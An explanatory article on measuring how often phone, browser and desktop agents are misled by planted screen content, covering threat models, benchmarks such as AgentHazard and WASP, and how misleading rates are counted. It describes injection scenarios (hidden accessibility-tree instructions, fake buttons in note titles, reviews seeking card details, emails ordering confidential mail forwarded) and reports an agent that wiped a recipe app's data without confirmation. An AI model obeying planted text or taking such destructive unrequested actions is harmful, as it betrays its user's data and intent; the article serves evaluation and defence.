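# Measuring how often computer-use agents are misled: rates, attack scenarios and their validity

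## What a computer-use agent sees and how screen content can steer it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a phone, web browser or desktop computer to carry out a task for its user. The user asks in ordinary language for something like ordering a product or adding a calendar entry, and the agent taps, clicks, scrolls and types in the same interface a person would use. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design common to the desktop, web and phone versions, in which one part perceives the screen, a large language model reasons and plans, and another part acts.

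Much of what appears on a screen comes from people other than the user or the app's maker, such as sellers, advertisers, correspondents and strangers on forums. An agent that reads their text can follow instructions in it instead of the user's. Researchers estimate how often this happens by planting such instructions and counting how often the agent is misled.

### Observe, choose, act

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who connect Claude models to a desktop, calls the basic cycle the "agent loop". The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at a given pixel position, or a short batch of actions. The model has no direct access to the machine, so the application performs the actions, takes a new screenshot and returns it. The cycle repeats until the model replies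 without requesting an action or the application reaches its step limit. OpenAI's guide describes the same exchange, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends letting the model write short scripts that operate the interface, so that one reply can contain a loop or a condition as well as a click.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, put the cycle into a formula. At step *t* the agent's action is

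*a*ₜ = *f*(*o*ₜ, *p*ᵤ, *p*ₛ, *H*ₜ)

where *f* is the model, *o*ₜ the observation of the current screen, *p*ᵤ the user's prompt, *p*ₛ the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and *H*ₜ the list of earlier actions, which some agents include and others leave out. An attacker who works through the screen replaces *o*ₜ with an altered version and leaves the request and the developer's instructions intact. If the altered observation produces a wrong action, the next screen follows from that action, so one bad step can feed the ones after it.

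Agents receive screenshots, structured text, or both. On a phone, the structured text is usually the accessibility tree, a list of interface elements with their labels, positions and properties that Android provides for assistive technologies. A browser agent may receive a similar tree or the page's raw HTML.

An app's accessibility tree can contain text that does not appear in a screenshot. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an Android app whose screen showed harmless text while its accessibility tree held an extra element with an instruction that nobody looking at the phone could see. They tested it on MobileRun, a framework for phone agents, with the open-weight model Gemma4:31B. The agent carried out the hidden instruction in 9 of 10 trials when it received only the tree, and in all 10 when it also received a screenshot, which did not show the instruction.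 Ten trials are few, but adding the screenshot did not stop the agent from following the instruction.

### The backbone model and the scaffold

An agent's backbone model is the language model that chooses its actions. The scaffold is everything else: the prompts, the screen reading, the memory, the action format and the method for finding where to click.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 116 phone tasks and an agent, M3A, which shows how the scaffold and the backbone divide the work. At each step, the scaffold gives the backbone a list of allowed actions, guidelines for operating a phone, the interface elements from the accessibility tree and a screenshot with a numbered box around each element. The backbone returns its reasoning and an action in a fixed format that refers to an element by its number, and the scaffold turns that number into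 a tap. The scaffold then calls the backbone again, with the screens from before and after the tap, to get a short summary of the step. These summaries serve as the agent's memory, so a misleading message that gets into one can stay with the agent after the screen has changed.

Rawles and colleagues also varied the backbone model and the scaffold separately. In the version of M3A that reads only the accessibility tree, GPT-4 Turbo completed 30.6% of the tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro 19.4% and Gemma 2 9.5%. With a bare scaffold that lacked the guidelines and summaries, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 19.8%, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro with the full scaffold. These scores are weak evidence about current models because the models tested are old. The more relevant finding here is that results depend on both the backbone and the scaffold, so a ranking that names only the model doesn't fully identify the system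 tested.

### How other people's text reaches the model

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the content of an ordinary web page by who wrote it. On a shopping site, the developer supplies the menus and the purchase button, users supply the reviews, marketplace sellers supply their own listings, and outside companies supply the advertisements, but it all arrives as one page. The type of action doesn't show whose content is involved either, because the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a stranger's review or open an advertisement, depending on the element under it.

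Phones mix sources in the same way. Deivasigamani and colleagues planted text in the body of a notification, the description of a calendar event, a grocery list in a notes app and the notes field of a contact called "Mom", among other places. An attacker can also use file names and product titles, because an agent has to read them to find the right file or product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote of its browser agent that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry planted text.

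An agent cannot skip this material, because many tasks consist of reading it. To summarize today's events, for example, the agent has to open the event descriptions. Once the text is in its context, the model cannot reliably separate it from the user's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace this weakness to the agent's single context memory, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the returned observations in one sequence. Textual separators mark where each begins, but nothing enforces different privileges for the three parts. In Anthropic's version of the loop, the screenshot returns to the model inside a new user message, labelled as a tool result.

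Ordinary software can enforce the separation between data and instructions. A database engine that receives a parameterised query never executes the user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because internally they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. He concludes that developers may never fully remove the weakness and should limit the damage instead. Training does reduce the weakness. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers over returned screenshots, but it still warns in its current documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands in page content against the user's instructions. OpenAI tells developers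 to treat screen text as untrusted and not to let it grant permission or override the user.

### A note with a misleading title

*Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentHazard, a benchmark for phone agents built by changing what real Android apps appear to show. In one harmless example, the user asks the agent to view a particular note in Markor, a note-taking app. Markor displays a list of files, and a file other than the requested note has a meaningless name.

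When the agent requests the state of the screen, the benchmark's software replaces the file's meaningless name with a title that reads like a prompt to click there to enable note viewing. It makes the change in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, so the two inputs agree. The backbone model's context now contains a request to view a note and text implying that viewing must first be enabled. The model reasons that it should enable viewing first and outputs a click on that element. No such function exists, and the element is still a file in a list, so the agent clicks the wrong file.

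The episode required no technical break-in. The app worked as its developers intended, the request was clear, and the agent's reasoning was sensible if the title is taken literally. A person would probably have noticed that the "button" was in a column of file names. The click does no harm here, but the same steps could lead an agent to click a payment button.

### Injection, misuse and accident

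Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads while working, rather than in the user's request. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

In user misuse, by contrast, the request itself is harmful in intent. Chen and colleagues describe a user who directs an agent to find and exploit security flaws in websites. Obeying would give the user what they wanted, so the agent should refuse, whereas an agent under injection should carry on with the user's task. Accidents involve no hostile party. The agent may misread an icon or click on an ordinary advertisement. The wrong click may look the same in each case, so researchers studying injection plant the content themselves and decide beforehand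 which action would count as following it.

The word "instructions" in the definition does not fit every attack well. For *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues collected 248 pieces of text from an attack called EIA, which tricks web agents into typing personal details into a planted page element. Human annotators found an explicit instruction in only 62 of them. The rest relied on looking like a natural part of the page. The term "manipulated content" covers both kinds, since it means text or images in the agent's view that a third party wrote or changed to steer it. The scope of this term is also disputed. A fake review that persuades an agent to buy a worse product manipulates it in a sense, but Villa and colleagues exclude such reviews from the scope of their defence because they see them as an old problem of platform moderation that also affects human shoppers.

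### Attack scenarios and threat models

To test an agent, researchers write attack scenarios. Each has four parts: the user's task, the place where the manipulated content appears, the wording of that content, and the action it is meant to cause. The table describes four published examples without reproducing their text.

| Source | User's task | Place | Wording | Action sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
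| Liu and colleagues, AgentHazard | View a note | Title of another note | Poses as a button that enables viewing | Click that title |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues | Summarise a grocery list | Body of the note | Lists the phone's build number as one more item | Open Settings and report the number |
| Villa and colleagues | Order the best-reviewed bow | Product review | Tells the agent to reply to the review | Disclose the user's card details |
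| Anthropic | Draft replies to meeting requests | White text in an email | Tells the agent to forward confidential mail | Send it to an outside address |

Changing any one part of an attack scenario makes it a different test. For example, the grocery list's wording disguises the attacker's request as part of the user's task, so an agent that would ignore a blunt command might still fetch the extra item.

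Whether a scenario is fair depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and try. In AgentHazard, the attacker can publish text through normal channels, such as posts, product descriptions and messages, but cannot alter the app's code or layout, the operating system's own screens or the agent. The attacker also cannot read the agent's prompt or memory. Liu and colleagues chose these limits because Android's permission system prevents unprivileged attackers from drawing pop-ups or inserting invisible elements in another app.

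Some attackers on the web control far more of a page than others. *WAInjectBench* contrasts a malicious user, who can only post comments or upload images, with the owner of the website, who can add pop-ups, insert page code or change individual pixels. Somebody who has hacked the site counts as its owner. *SnapGuard* (2026), a study of attack detection for agents that work from screenshots, makes nearly the same distinction, between a seller who uploads a doctored product photo and an owner who controls the whole rendered page. Tests with a malicious user concern honest sites with some dishonest visitors, which describes most large platforms. Tests with a malicious owner concern hostile or compromised sites, so a high rate in those tests does not imply a high rate on honest sites. Some attacks fit both categories. VPI, for example, uses pop-ups, which require control of the page, and also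 emails and messages, which anybody can send. *WAInjectBench* lists it under malicious users in its summary table but attributes it to a website owner in the accompanying description.

What an attacker knows matters as much as what they can access. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) tested pop-ups that quoted the user's request, and found that replacing the request with alternatives, such as a guess based on the screen, cut the attack's success by 61% in relative terms. The retitled note in Markor also fits the user's task closely enough to suggest the attacker knew it, although a stranger could have guessed it because people open a notes app to view notes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, acknowledges that competitors knew more than attackers normally would. They read the whole conversation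 up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause.

All these choices affect the reported percentage, which is the number of events divided by the number of trials. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 40 trials of Mobile-Use, another phone-agent framework, with the model Qwen3.6:35B. The agent completed the attacker's task in 6 trials, took at least one step towards it in 11, and adopted the planted instruction in its reasoning or plan in 13. The rate is therefore 15%, 27.5% or 32.5%, depending on which outcome is counted. The pop-up study's figure of 92.7%, on a set of desktop tasks, is the share of all actions by attacked agents that were clicks on a pop-up, so an agent stuck clicking one pop-up raises the figure with every click. The choice of scenarios also affects the rate. With Gemma4:31B, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.82 on MobileRun and 0.75 on Mobile-Use, but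 the MobileRun average includes a ninth type of attack, aimed at a feature Mobile-Use lacks, which succeeded every time. Over the eight types that both frameworks faced, the rates were 0.80 and 0.75. Interpreting any such rate therefore requires knowing what counts as an event, what counts as a trial, and who chose the trials.

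## The misleading rate: what it counts and what it misses

The retitled note in Markor comes from AgentHazard, a benchmark that *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced in July 2025 with 58 tasks on an emulated Android phone. The April 2026 revision, for the mobile-systems conference MobiSys, has 122 live tasks across 12 apps and a static set of more than 3,000 single-screen scenarios from 33 commercial apps. The benchmark's main measure is the misleading rate (MR), the share of attacked runs in which the agent takes an action the researchers had defined in advance as misled.

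A program can compute MR by comparing the agent's logged actions with a rule, so the measure is repeatable and nobody has to read and judge the runs. But the researchers must guess beforehand what a misled agent will do, and the rule misses misled agents that do something else.

### How AgentHazard changes the screen

AgentHazard adds two programs to AndroidWorld, the benchmark that supplied the M3A agent. One is an ordinary Android app that listens for accessibility events, the signals Android sends when the screen changes. For each scenario, a configuration file specifies the app, screen and element to target, and the replacement text with its font size and colours. The file can also list elements that must be present or absent before the change. When the conditions are met, the app draws the new text over the old element in a matching style.

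The other program sits between the agent and the emulator. It passes the altered screen to the agent, records the agent's action and checks whether it matches the misled action for that scenario.

The planted texts average about 10 tokens and never exceed 30. Each live task contains only one planted text, so that Liu and colleagues can trace a misled action to it.

Drawing over the screen saves researchers a lot of work, because they don't have to edit an app's database or get a planted post past a recommendation algorithm, and a new scenario needs only one configuration file. However, it changes only the agent's view. The file in Markor keeps its old name in storage, so an agent that opened it or searched for the planted title would see the original text, unless the configuration covered the next screen too. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a later live benchmark with 13 Android apps, plants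 content in the apps' own data instead. It loads malicious posts and channel messages into local servers for the social apps Mastodon and Mattermost before the task begins. A planted post then stays the same wherever the agent sees it, which matters most in long tasks where the agent returns to an item. This method requires control of each app's data, which researchers rarely have for commercial apps.

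### The formula, and ten runs worked by hand

Every AgentHazard scenario comes with a rule that pairs a screen state with an action. The 2026 version studies two misled actions. In a click scenario, the agent is misled if it taps inside the target region, normally the element with the planted text. In a termination scenario, it is misled if it ends the task. Write *s*ₜ for the screen state at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the agent's action there, and *r*ᵢ for the rule of run *i*. Then

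*m*ᵢ = 1 if (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) matches *r*ᵢ at any step *t*, and 0 otherwise

MR = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*

A run counts towards MR at most once, however many times the agent taps the region, whereas in the pop-up study every further click raised the figure. One match is enough for the run to count, whatever the agent does afterwards. Longer runs and runs with more rules therefore have more chances to match.

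An experiment in the 2025 version, on 18 tasks with M3A and GPT-4o, shows the effect of having more rules. Using five copies of a click text instead of one lowered MR from 38.9% to 33.3%. A mixture of three texts, designed to make the agent click, navigate away and end the task, produced an MR of 83.3%, the highest in the experiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that diverse attacks are more effective. That may be true, but part of the rise comes from how MR is counted, because an agent facing the mixture could be counted as misled in three different ways.

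AgentHazard also reports the success rate drop, which compares task success in clean runs, without manipulated content, with task success in attacked runs:

ΔSR = SR(clean) − SR(attacked)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, once without planted content and once with it.

| Task | Clean run | Attacked run: matches the rule? | Attacked run: result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | no | succeeds |
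| 2 | succeeds | no | succeeds |
| 3 | succeeds | yes | succeeds |
| 4 | succeeds | yes | fails |
| 5 | succeeds | yes | fails |
| 6 | succeeds | no | fails |
| 7 | fails | yes | fails |
| 8 | fails | no | fails |
| 9 | fails | no | fails |
| 10 | fails | no | succeeds |

Tasks 3, 4, 5 and 7 match the rule, so the misleading rate is 4/10, or 40%. The agent succeeds in six clean runs and four attacked ones, so its success rate drops 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%.

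Only two of the four misled runs, those on tasks 4 and 5, failed because the agent was misled. On task 3 the agent tapped the planted item, saw that it was in the wrong place, went back and finished. On task 7 it was misled but would have failed anyway. Task 6 adds to the drop but not to MR. The planted text may have confused the agent without getting it to do what the text asked, or the agent may just have had a bad run. On task 10 the agent was lucky and succeeded only when the planted text was present. The drop of two tasks is therefore two lost to misled actions, plus one lost otherwise, minus one gained.

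### Why the success drop cannot stand in for MR

The results below come from the 2026 live tests by Liu and colleagues. The models are now old, but the figures clearly show how the two measures behave.

| Agent and backbone model | Clean success | Attacked success | Drop (points) | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid, GPT-4o-mini | 5.3% | 7.4% | −2.1 | 32.4% |
| M3A, GPT-4o-mini | 21.1% | 4.1% | 17.0 | 59.0% |
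| M3A, GPT-4o | 47.4% | 18.9% | 28.5 | 50.5% |
| Aria UI, GPT-4o | 32.9% | 24.2% | 8.7 | 50.0% |
| UGround, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 15.6% | 31.1 | 49.6% |

AutoDroid with GPT-4o-mini succeeded slightly more often under attack than without it. Judged by the drop in success alone, it looks immune, yet it took the misled action in almost a third of its runs. This is a floor effect, since attacked success cannot fall below zero and the drop therefore can never exceed clean success, which here was 5.3%. The small rise under attack probably means nothing, because 2.1% of 122 tasks is between two and three tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute similar small rises in the 2025 version mainly to randomness in the models' output.

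The floor can also reverse a ranking. M3A lost 28.5 points with GPT-4o and 17.0 with GPT-4o-mini, which makes the better model look more vulnerable. As a share of clean success, however, GPT-4o-mini lost about 81% and GPT-4o about 60%, and MR also ranks GPT-4o-mini as more vulnerable. Dividing by clean success is unreliable when clean success is small. By that calculation, the attack improved AutoDroid's success with GPT-4o-mini by 40%.

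A low MR is also not evidence that a weak agent resists attacks, because the agent may have been too confused to carry out even the attacker's action. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) used their own misleading rate on phone agents and excluded AppAgent with the small model Gemma 4 E4B IT. It completed only 4.2% of clean tasks, and they judged its rate uninformative. AgentHazard includes AutoDroid with GPT-4o-mini, which did hardly better at 5.3%. Excluding such agents is defensible when measuring how safe a usable product is.

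Aria UI and UGround, both with GPT-4o, were misled about equally often, but UGround's success rate fell more than three times as much. The floor explains little of this, since Aria UI lost only about a quarter of its clean successes and UGround lost two thirds. Aria UI may have recovered more often, as on task 3 in the example, or it may have been misled on tasks it would have failed anyway. The two totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Counting the misled runs that still succeeded would help, and a live test makes this possible as long as runs continue after the first misled action. AgentHazard's software has an optional setting that stops a run at that point. The setting doesn't affect MR, but it gives the agent no chance to recover, so the success rate under attack is no longer meaningful.

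An attack can also raise the success rate. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on choices among several candidates, such as the cheapest product in a list of search results, with text planted to steer the agent to a particular candidate. For the agent AppAgent with the model Qwen2.5-VL, one attack raised the share of runs that ended in any choice from 42.0% to 72.4%, and the share that ended in an acceptable choice from 28.4% to 46.9%. In 45.8% of attacked runs, the agent picked the attacker's candidate when it had not done so in the matching run without the attack. Without the attack, this agent often kept scrolling and filtering without making a choice. The planted text pushed it to choose, and sometimes the attacker's candidate also satisfied the user's request. In some of the tasks every candidate did. If a user asks for any umbrella and the agent picks the one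 whose seller planted text, the task counts as completed, so measuring the attack by the drop in success rate can show an improvement even though the agent was misled.

The misleading rate (MR) can also be measured on tasks that no agent can complete. Li and colleagues included requests that the app could not fulfil, such as sending a text message from a note-taking app. The success rate on these requests cannot drop, but agents still took the misled action on 67.7% of them on average.

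### Runs that fit the rule badly

The 2025 version describes a run in which Aria UI with GPT-4o had to delete one named recipe from the recipe app Broccoli. The agent encountered planted text stating that the task was infeasible. The natural misled action for such a message is to give up, but the agent decided that the app was corrupted and tried to repair it. It cleared the app's data in Android's settings without asking for confirmation, which deleted all the user's recipes.

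Whether a termination rule would count this run depends on how the rule is worded. None of the damaging steps matches it, because taps in the settings app are neither an ending nor a click in a target region. If the rule accepts an ending on any screen, the run counts toward MR when the agent finally stops, which is its one harmless step. If the rule accepts an ending only on the screen with the planted text, the run may count as not misled. The success rate records a failure, but it would do the same if the agent had declined the task. To detect the loss, the benchmark would have to compare the user's data before and after the run. More generally, MR gives every misled action equal weight. The clicks in AgentHazard are harmless by design, so the rate measures how often agents are misled but not how much harm results.

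The MR can also miss cases where an agent responds to the planted text with an action that the scenario's rule does not match. The 2025 version had a third type of scenario, "navigate", whose text was meant to make the agent leave the screen, for instance by pressing the home button. Even with the most elaborate wording, these scenarios had an average MR of only 8.5%, against 34.9% for clicks. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Agents seldom need to navigate between apps, and they often responded to the planted text by clicking something instead of issuing a navigation command. The rule for navigate scenarios does not count those clicks.

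The drop in success rate suggests that the rule missed some misled runs. With text of medium complexity, T3A running GPT-4o had a navigate MR of 4.2% and lost 16.5 points of task success. Even if every run counted as misled had failed as a result, those runs would explain only 4.2 of the 16.5 points. Chance may explain some of the rest, but much of it is likely due to agents reacting in ways the rule doesn't list. A rule that also counted clicks would catch more of these runs, but it would also catch more clicks unrelated to the text. The 2026 version studies only clicking and terminating.

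Termination has the opposite problem, because agents often end tasks without being misled. AgentHazard writes this misled action as (terminate, ∅), an ending with no target region. Read literally, that includes the normal ending of a successful run. The published figures hardly fit this reading unless termination scenarios were rare. The agent UI-TARS completed 52.4% of its attacked tasks but had a misleading rate of 8.8%, and the literal reading would count every completed task in a termination scenario as misled. Anyone who reimplements the benchmark has to decide which endings count as misled.

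Even with successful endings excluded, the rate still counts agents that give up early. Some agents often declare a task finished or impossible when it is neither, and each such ending matches the rule whether or not the agent paid attention to the planted text. The 2025 results seem to show this pattern. Under the simplest wording, a bare command, T3A with DeepSeek-R1 had an MR of 5.0% for clicks, 0% for navigation and 26.7% for termination. Its success rate in the termination scenarios was 4.1 points higher than in clean runs. If the text had caused the agent to abandon a quarter of its tasks, we would expect success to fall. The result is easier to explain if many of those endings came in runs that were failing anyway. AutoDroid with the same model shows a similar spread, with 3.3% for clicks and 33.3% for termination, and its success rate fell by less than one point.

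### Subtracting the clean runs

Applying the same rule to clean runs corrects for agents that tend to end runs early anyway. If an agent ends 35% of attacked runs early and 30% of clean ones, its MR is 35%, but only the 5-point difference can be attributed to the planted text. For a click rule, the clean rate is the share of clean runs in which the agent taps the same element when it shows its original text. This rate will usually be small, because the agent seldom has a reason to open the wrong file. The correction therefore matters most for termination and for tasks in which the agent might well have chosen the attacker's target by itself.

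To see what the subtraction estimates, imagine knowing for each scenario what the agent would do both with and without the planted content. Let

- *a* be the share of scenarios in which it takes the misled action only when the content is present,
- *b* the share in which it takes that action either way,
- *c* the share in which it takes that action only when the content is absent.

The influence of interest is *a*. An attacked run matches the rule in the scenarios counted by *a* and *b*, and a clean run in those counted by *b* and *c*, so

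MR = *a* + *b*

clean rate = *b* + *c*

MR − clean rate = *a* − *c*

The raw MR overstates the influence by *b*, the runs that would have matched anyway. The difference understates it by *c*, the runs in which the content stopped the agent from taking an action it would otherwise have taken. The true influence lies between the two, so for the early quitter it is between 5% and 35%. It is probably near the lower end, because a message that a task is impossible will seldom persuade an agent to carry on. Real agents vary from run to run, so they have a probability of taking the action instead of a fixed response, and the difference estimates the average change in that probability.

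Hu and colleagues apply the correction to each pair of runs. By default, they run every task ten times, with the same random seed for the clean and attacked versions, and count an attack as successful only if the attacked run chose the target and the matching clean run did not. This removes cases in which the agent would have picked the target anyway, but not those in which the two runs differ by chance. If the planted text had no effect, the agent picked the target in a fifth of all runs, and the two runs in a pair were independent, only the attacked run would pick the target in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs. Subtracting the clean rate from the attacked rate would correctly give zero. Matching the seeds is meant to make the two runs behave alike, but the planted text changes the model's input, so the same seed needn't lead to the same choice.

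If *p* is the chance of picking the target, this false rate is *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 25%. The 45.8% for AppAgent with Qwen2.5-VL is far above that limit, but chance alone could produce the 7.4% that Hu and colleagues report for AppAgent with Qwen3-VL under a weaker attack. Under the strong attacks, choices of the target also rose sharply while the other candidates kept roughly their order of popularity, which is further evidence of steering.

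A properly done clean-run comparison shows that the planted content changed how often agents took the action, but not which property of the content was responsible. AgentHazard replaces text, so an attacked screen lacks the original words as well as containing new ones. If the agent needed the original words, their absence alone might make it give up. A third set of runs with neutral text of the same length in the same place would test for this.

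*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that call software tools, describes the ideal comparison as what the agent would do if its observations still supplied all the task-relevant evidence and details but did not steer it further. The defence uses this only as a conceptual baseline, which it approximates by weakening features of the text that could control the agent. The baseline would be even harder to construct for a phone screen, because the same words often carry both information and steering. For example, a title may falsely claim that a function must first be enabled, and an agent that believes the claim needs no instruction to click. Removing the steering while keeping the information would require deciding whether the title is information or steering.

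The comparison also covers sets of runs, so it can't show which individual runs the attack changed. If an agent quits early in 35 of 100 attacked runs and 30 of 100 clean ones, nobody can identify the five that the text caused. Some of the excess may also come from agents that lost track of the task after reading the text and eventually quit, without ever accepting what it said. The subtraction rightly counts them as affected by the attack, although "misled" suggests something closer to obedience.

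### One screen or a whole task

AgentHazard's static set avoids several of these difficulties because each test involves only a single action. Liu and colleagues collected screenshots and accessibility trees from commercial apps such as YouTube and Airbnb. Human annotators selected screens where a third party could plausibly write something and wrote one-step tasks for them. A language model wrote most of the planted texts, and software inserted them into the screenshot and the tree. The agent receives the altered screen and outputs one action, which ends the test.

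Testing agents on a fixed screen requires no emulator, so it avoids network failures and can include commercial apps with changing content and user accounts. Every agent is shown the same screen with the planted text on it, whereas an agent in a live run may never reach that text. The correct answer is always an action on some screen element, so ending the task is always wrong, which removes most of the ambiguity from the termination rule.

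When an agent takes only one action, it cannot be misled and succeed in the same run, so each response is correct, misled or some other error. The two measures are therefore more closely related than in live runs. Claude 4 Sonnet, given both screenshot and text, fell from 74.5% correct to 55.1%, a drop of 19.4 points, while its MR was 11.3%. Misled actions can explain at most 11.3 points of that drop. At least 8.1 points, over 40% of the drop, must come from other errors, which the MR does not count.

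A static test records only the agent's first action, so it misses cases where the agent notices its mistake and goes back, as on task 3 in the worked example, and cases where a small mistake grows. In the Broccoli run, it would have recorded one step of the supposed repair, probably as an "other error", and missed the deleted recipes.

AgentHazard's average misleading rate (MR) is 42.0% in live tests and 36.1% in static ones, but these averages cover different agents and models, so they don't show the effect of the test format. Closer comparisons give mixed results. M3A with GPT-4o had a live MR of 50.5%, lower than the static MR of 63.2% for GPT-4o with screenshot and text. T3A with DeepSeek-R1 had a live MR of 41.4%, higher than the static MR of 29.8% for the same model with text alone. Even within these pairs, the apps, tasks and planted texts differ.

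Li and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested the same attacks in both formats, on 546 tasks in 13 apps. Their threat model is harsher than AgentHazard's, since the attacker publishes the app and builds the misleading content into it. In the static test, an agent was misled if its first action was to select a decoy button. In the live test, it was misled if it clicked the decoy within five steps. The average misleading rate was 77.4% in the static test and 67.2% in the live test. The extra steps should have given agents more chances to be misled, so something else in the live runs must have lowered the rate.

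Li and colleagues examined the cases where the live rate was lower. For agents that read text, 47.3% of these came from differences between the planned screen and the working app, such as a decoy that ended up at another position in the accessibility tree. Another 43.8% came from the agent choosing differently the second time. For agents that read screenshots, 63.8% came from the agent failing to recognise the planted content once the real app displayed it, and 16.8% from the agent failing to execute its action. Recovery does not contribute to this gap, because the study counts a click whatever follows. The gap mostly reflects how faithfully the static screen represents the real one and how consistently the agent decides. The study's design also favours the static test, because Li and colleagues had a program tune the wording of the attacks against static screens.

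The ten-point gap is an average over 56 combinations of agent, model and task type, and in a few of them the live rate was higher than the static rate. On AndroidWorld's original tasks, AppAgent with GPT-4o selected the decoy in 69.2% of static tests and 80.8% of live ones. A static rate is therefore not a safe upper limit on how often the same agent will select the decoy in a running app.

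## Encountering, attempting and completing: rates for different stages of one failure

An attack in AgentHazard succeeds with a single misled action, either a tap or ending the task. Most attackers have goals that take several actions. To steal a file, for example, they need the agent to read the planted text, find the file, attach it to a message and send it, and the agent can fail or return to the user's task at any step. Researchers measure how often agents are misled at different stages of this process, and they often call the result an attack success rate whichever stage they measured.

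| Stage | Event | Rate and possible denominators |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | The manipulated content enters the agent's input | Encounter rate: share of attacked runs |
| Attempt | The agent takes a first step towards the attacker's goal | Attempt rate: share of attacked runs, or of runs with an encounter |
| Completion | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | Completion rate: share of attacked runs, of encounters or of attempts |
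| Disclosure | The agent tells the user what happened | Disclosure rate: share of attempts or of completions |

The misleading rate (MR) is calculated over all attacked runs. In a click scenario, the attack's whole goal is a single tap, so an attempt is also a completion. In more harmful attacks, tapping a planted element would usually be only the first step, so MR is best read as an attempt rate when used as a guide to them. In live tests, MR also depends on the encounter rate.

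Disclosure matters because a user who hears about a payment or a changed password may still be able to reverse it. The public competition described earlier counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user.

### One hundred runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the comments on a shared document, and one comment tells the agent to email the company's customer list to an outside address. Researchers run the task 100 times. The agent opens the comments in 80 runs and fails to reach them in the other 20. In 48 runs it then opens the customer list, which the researchers count as the first step. It sends the list in 12 runs, and in 3 of those it mentions the email in its summary.

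| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 80/100 | 80% |
| Attempt, all runs | 48/100 | 48% |
| Attempt, given encounter | 48/80 | 60% |
| Completion, all runs | 12/100 | 12% |
| Completion, given encounter | 12/80 | 15% |
| Completion, given attempt | 12/48 | 25% |
| Completion without disclosure, all runs | 9/100 | 9% |

A researcher could reasonably call several of these rates the attack success rate, and they range from 9% to 60%. An MR would be 48% if its rule matched opening the list and 12% if its rule matched pressing "send".

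The overall completion rate is the product of three of the others:

completion = encounter × attempt given encounter × completion given attempt

0.12 = 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.25

Now suppose the developer installs a better backbone model. The agent always finds the comments, follows the planted one only 40% of the time, and completes the leak in 90% of those cases. Its completion rate is 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%. The agent now leaks the list three times as often as before, even though it is less likely to follow the planted comment once it finds it.

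### Three benchmarks that measure two stages

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 492 risky tasks in a virtual desktop. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent intended the risky act. A rule then checked whether the act had happened. On average, the agents were judged to intend the risky act in 84.93% of runs and completed it in 59.64%.

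These totals include 238 tasks in which the risk comes from the user's own request, so they are not rates of indirect prompt injection. For the 254 tasks with a risk in the environment, intention was 89.12% and completion 60.29%. The gap varies a lot within that group. Intention and completion were 89.8% and 88.9% for on-screen text that induces a risky act, but 84.9% and 20.5% for fake account logins. Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk and made some triggers easier, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

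An agent can complete a risky act without intending to. Llama 3.2 90B completed the risky act in 72.0% of the pop-up tasks but showed intention in only 66.3%. Agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small "X" and hit the advertisement. A rule that checks only for the click counts these accidents as completions.

Yang and colleagues also report that 64.59% of agents with risky intention failed to complete the act, but this is inconsistent with their totals. If it were true, the agent would have both shown intention and completed the act in only about 30% of all runs. Even if the 15% of runs without intention were all completed, the total completion rate would be 45%, well short of the reported 59.64%. The 64.59% is probably the share of uncompleted runs in which the agent had shown intention, which would fit the totals.

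*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can post issues and comments like any other user, and tries to make the agent do things like delete a project or change an email address. GPT-4o judges whether the agent was diverted from the user's task, which gives the intermediate rate. A rule then checks the site's final state to see whether the attacker succeeded, which gives the end-to-end rate. OpenAI's o1 had an intermediate rate of 85.7% and an end-to-end rate of 16.7%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 53.6% and 3.6%.

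Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half the cases, its first action after encountering the planted text served the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task, but often it took irrelevant actions while still reasoning towards the attacker's goal, a pattern they call "security by incompetence".

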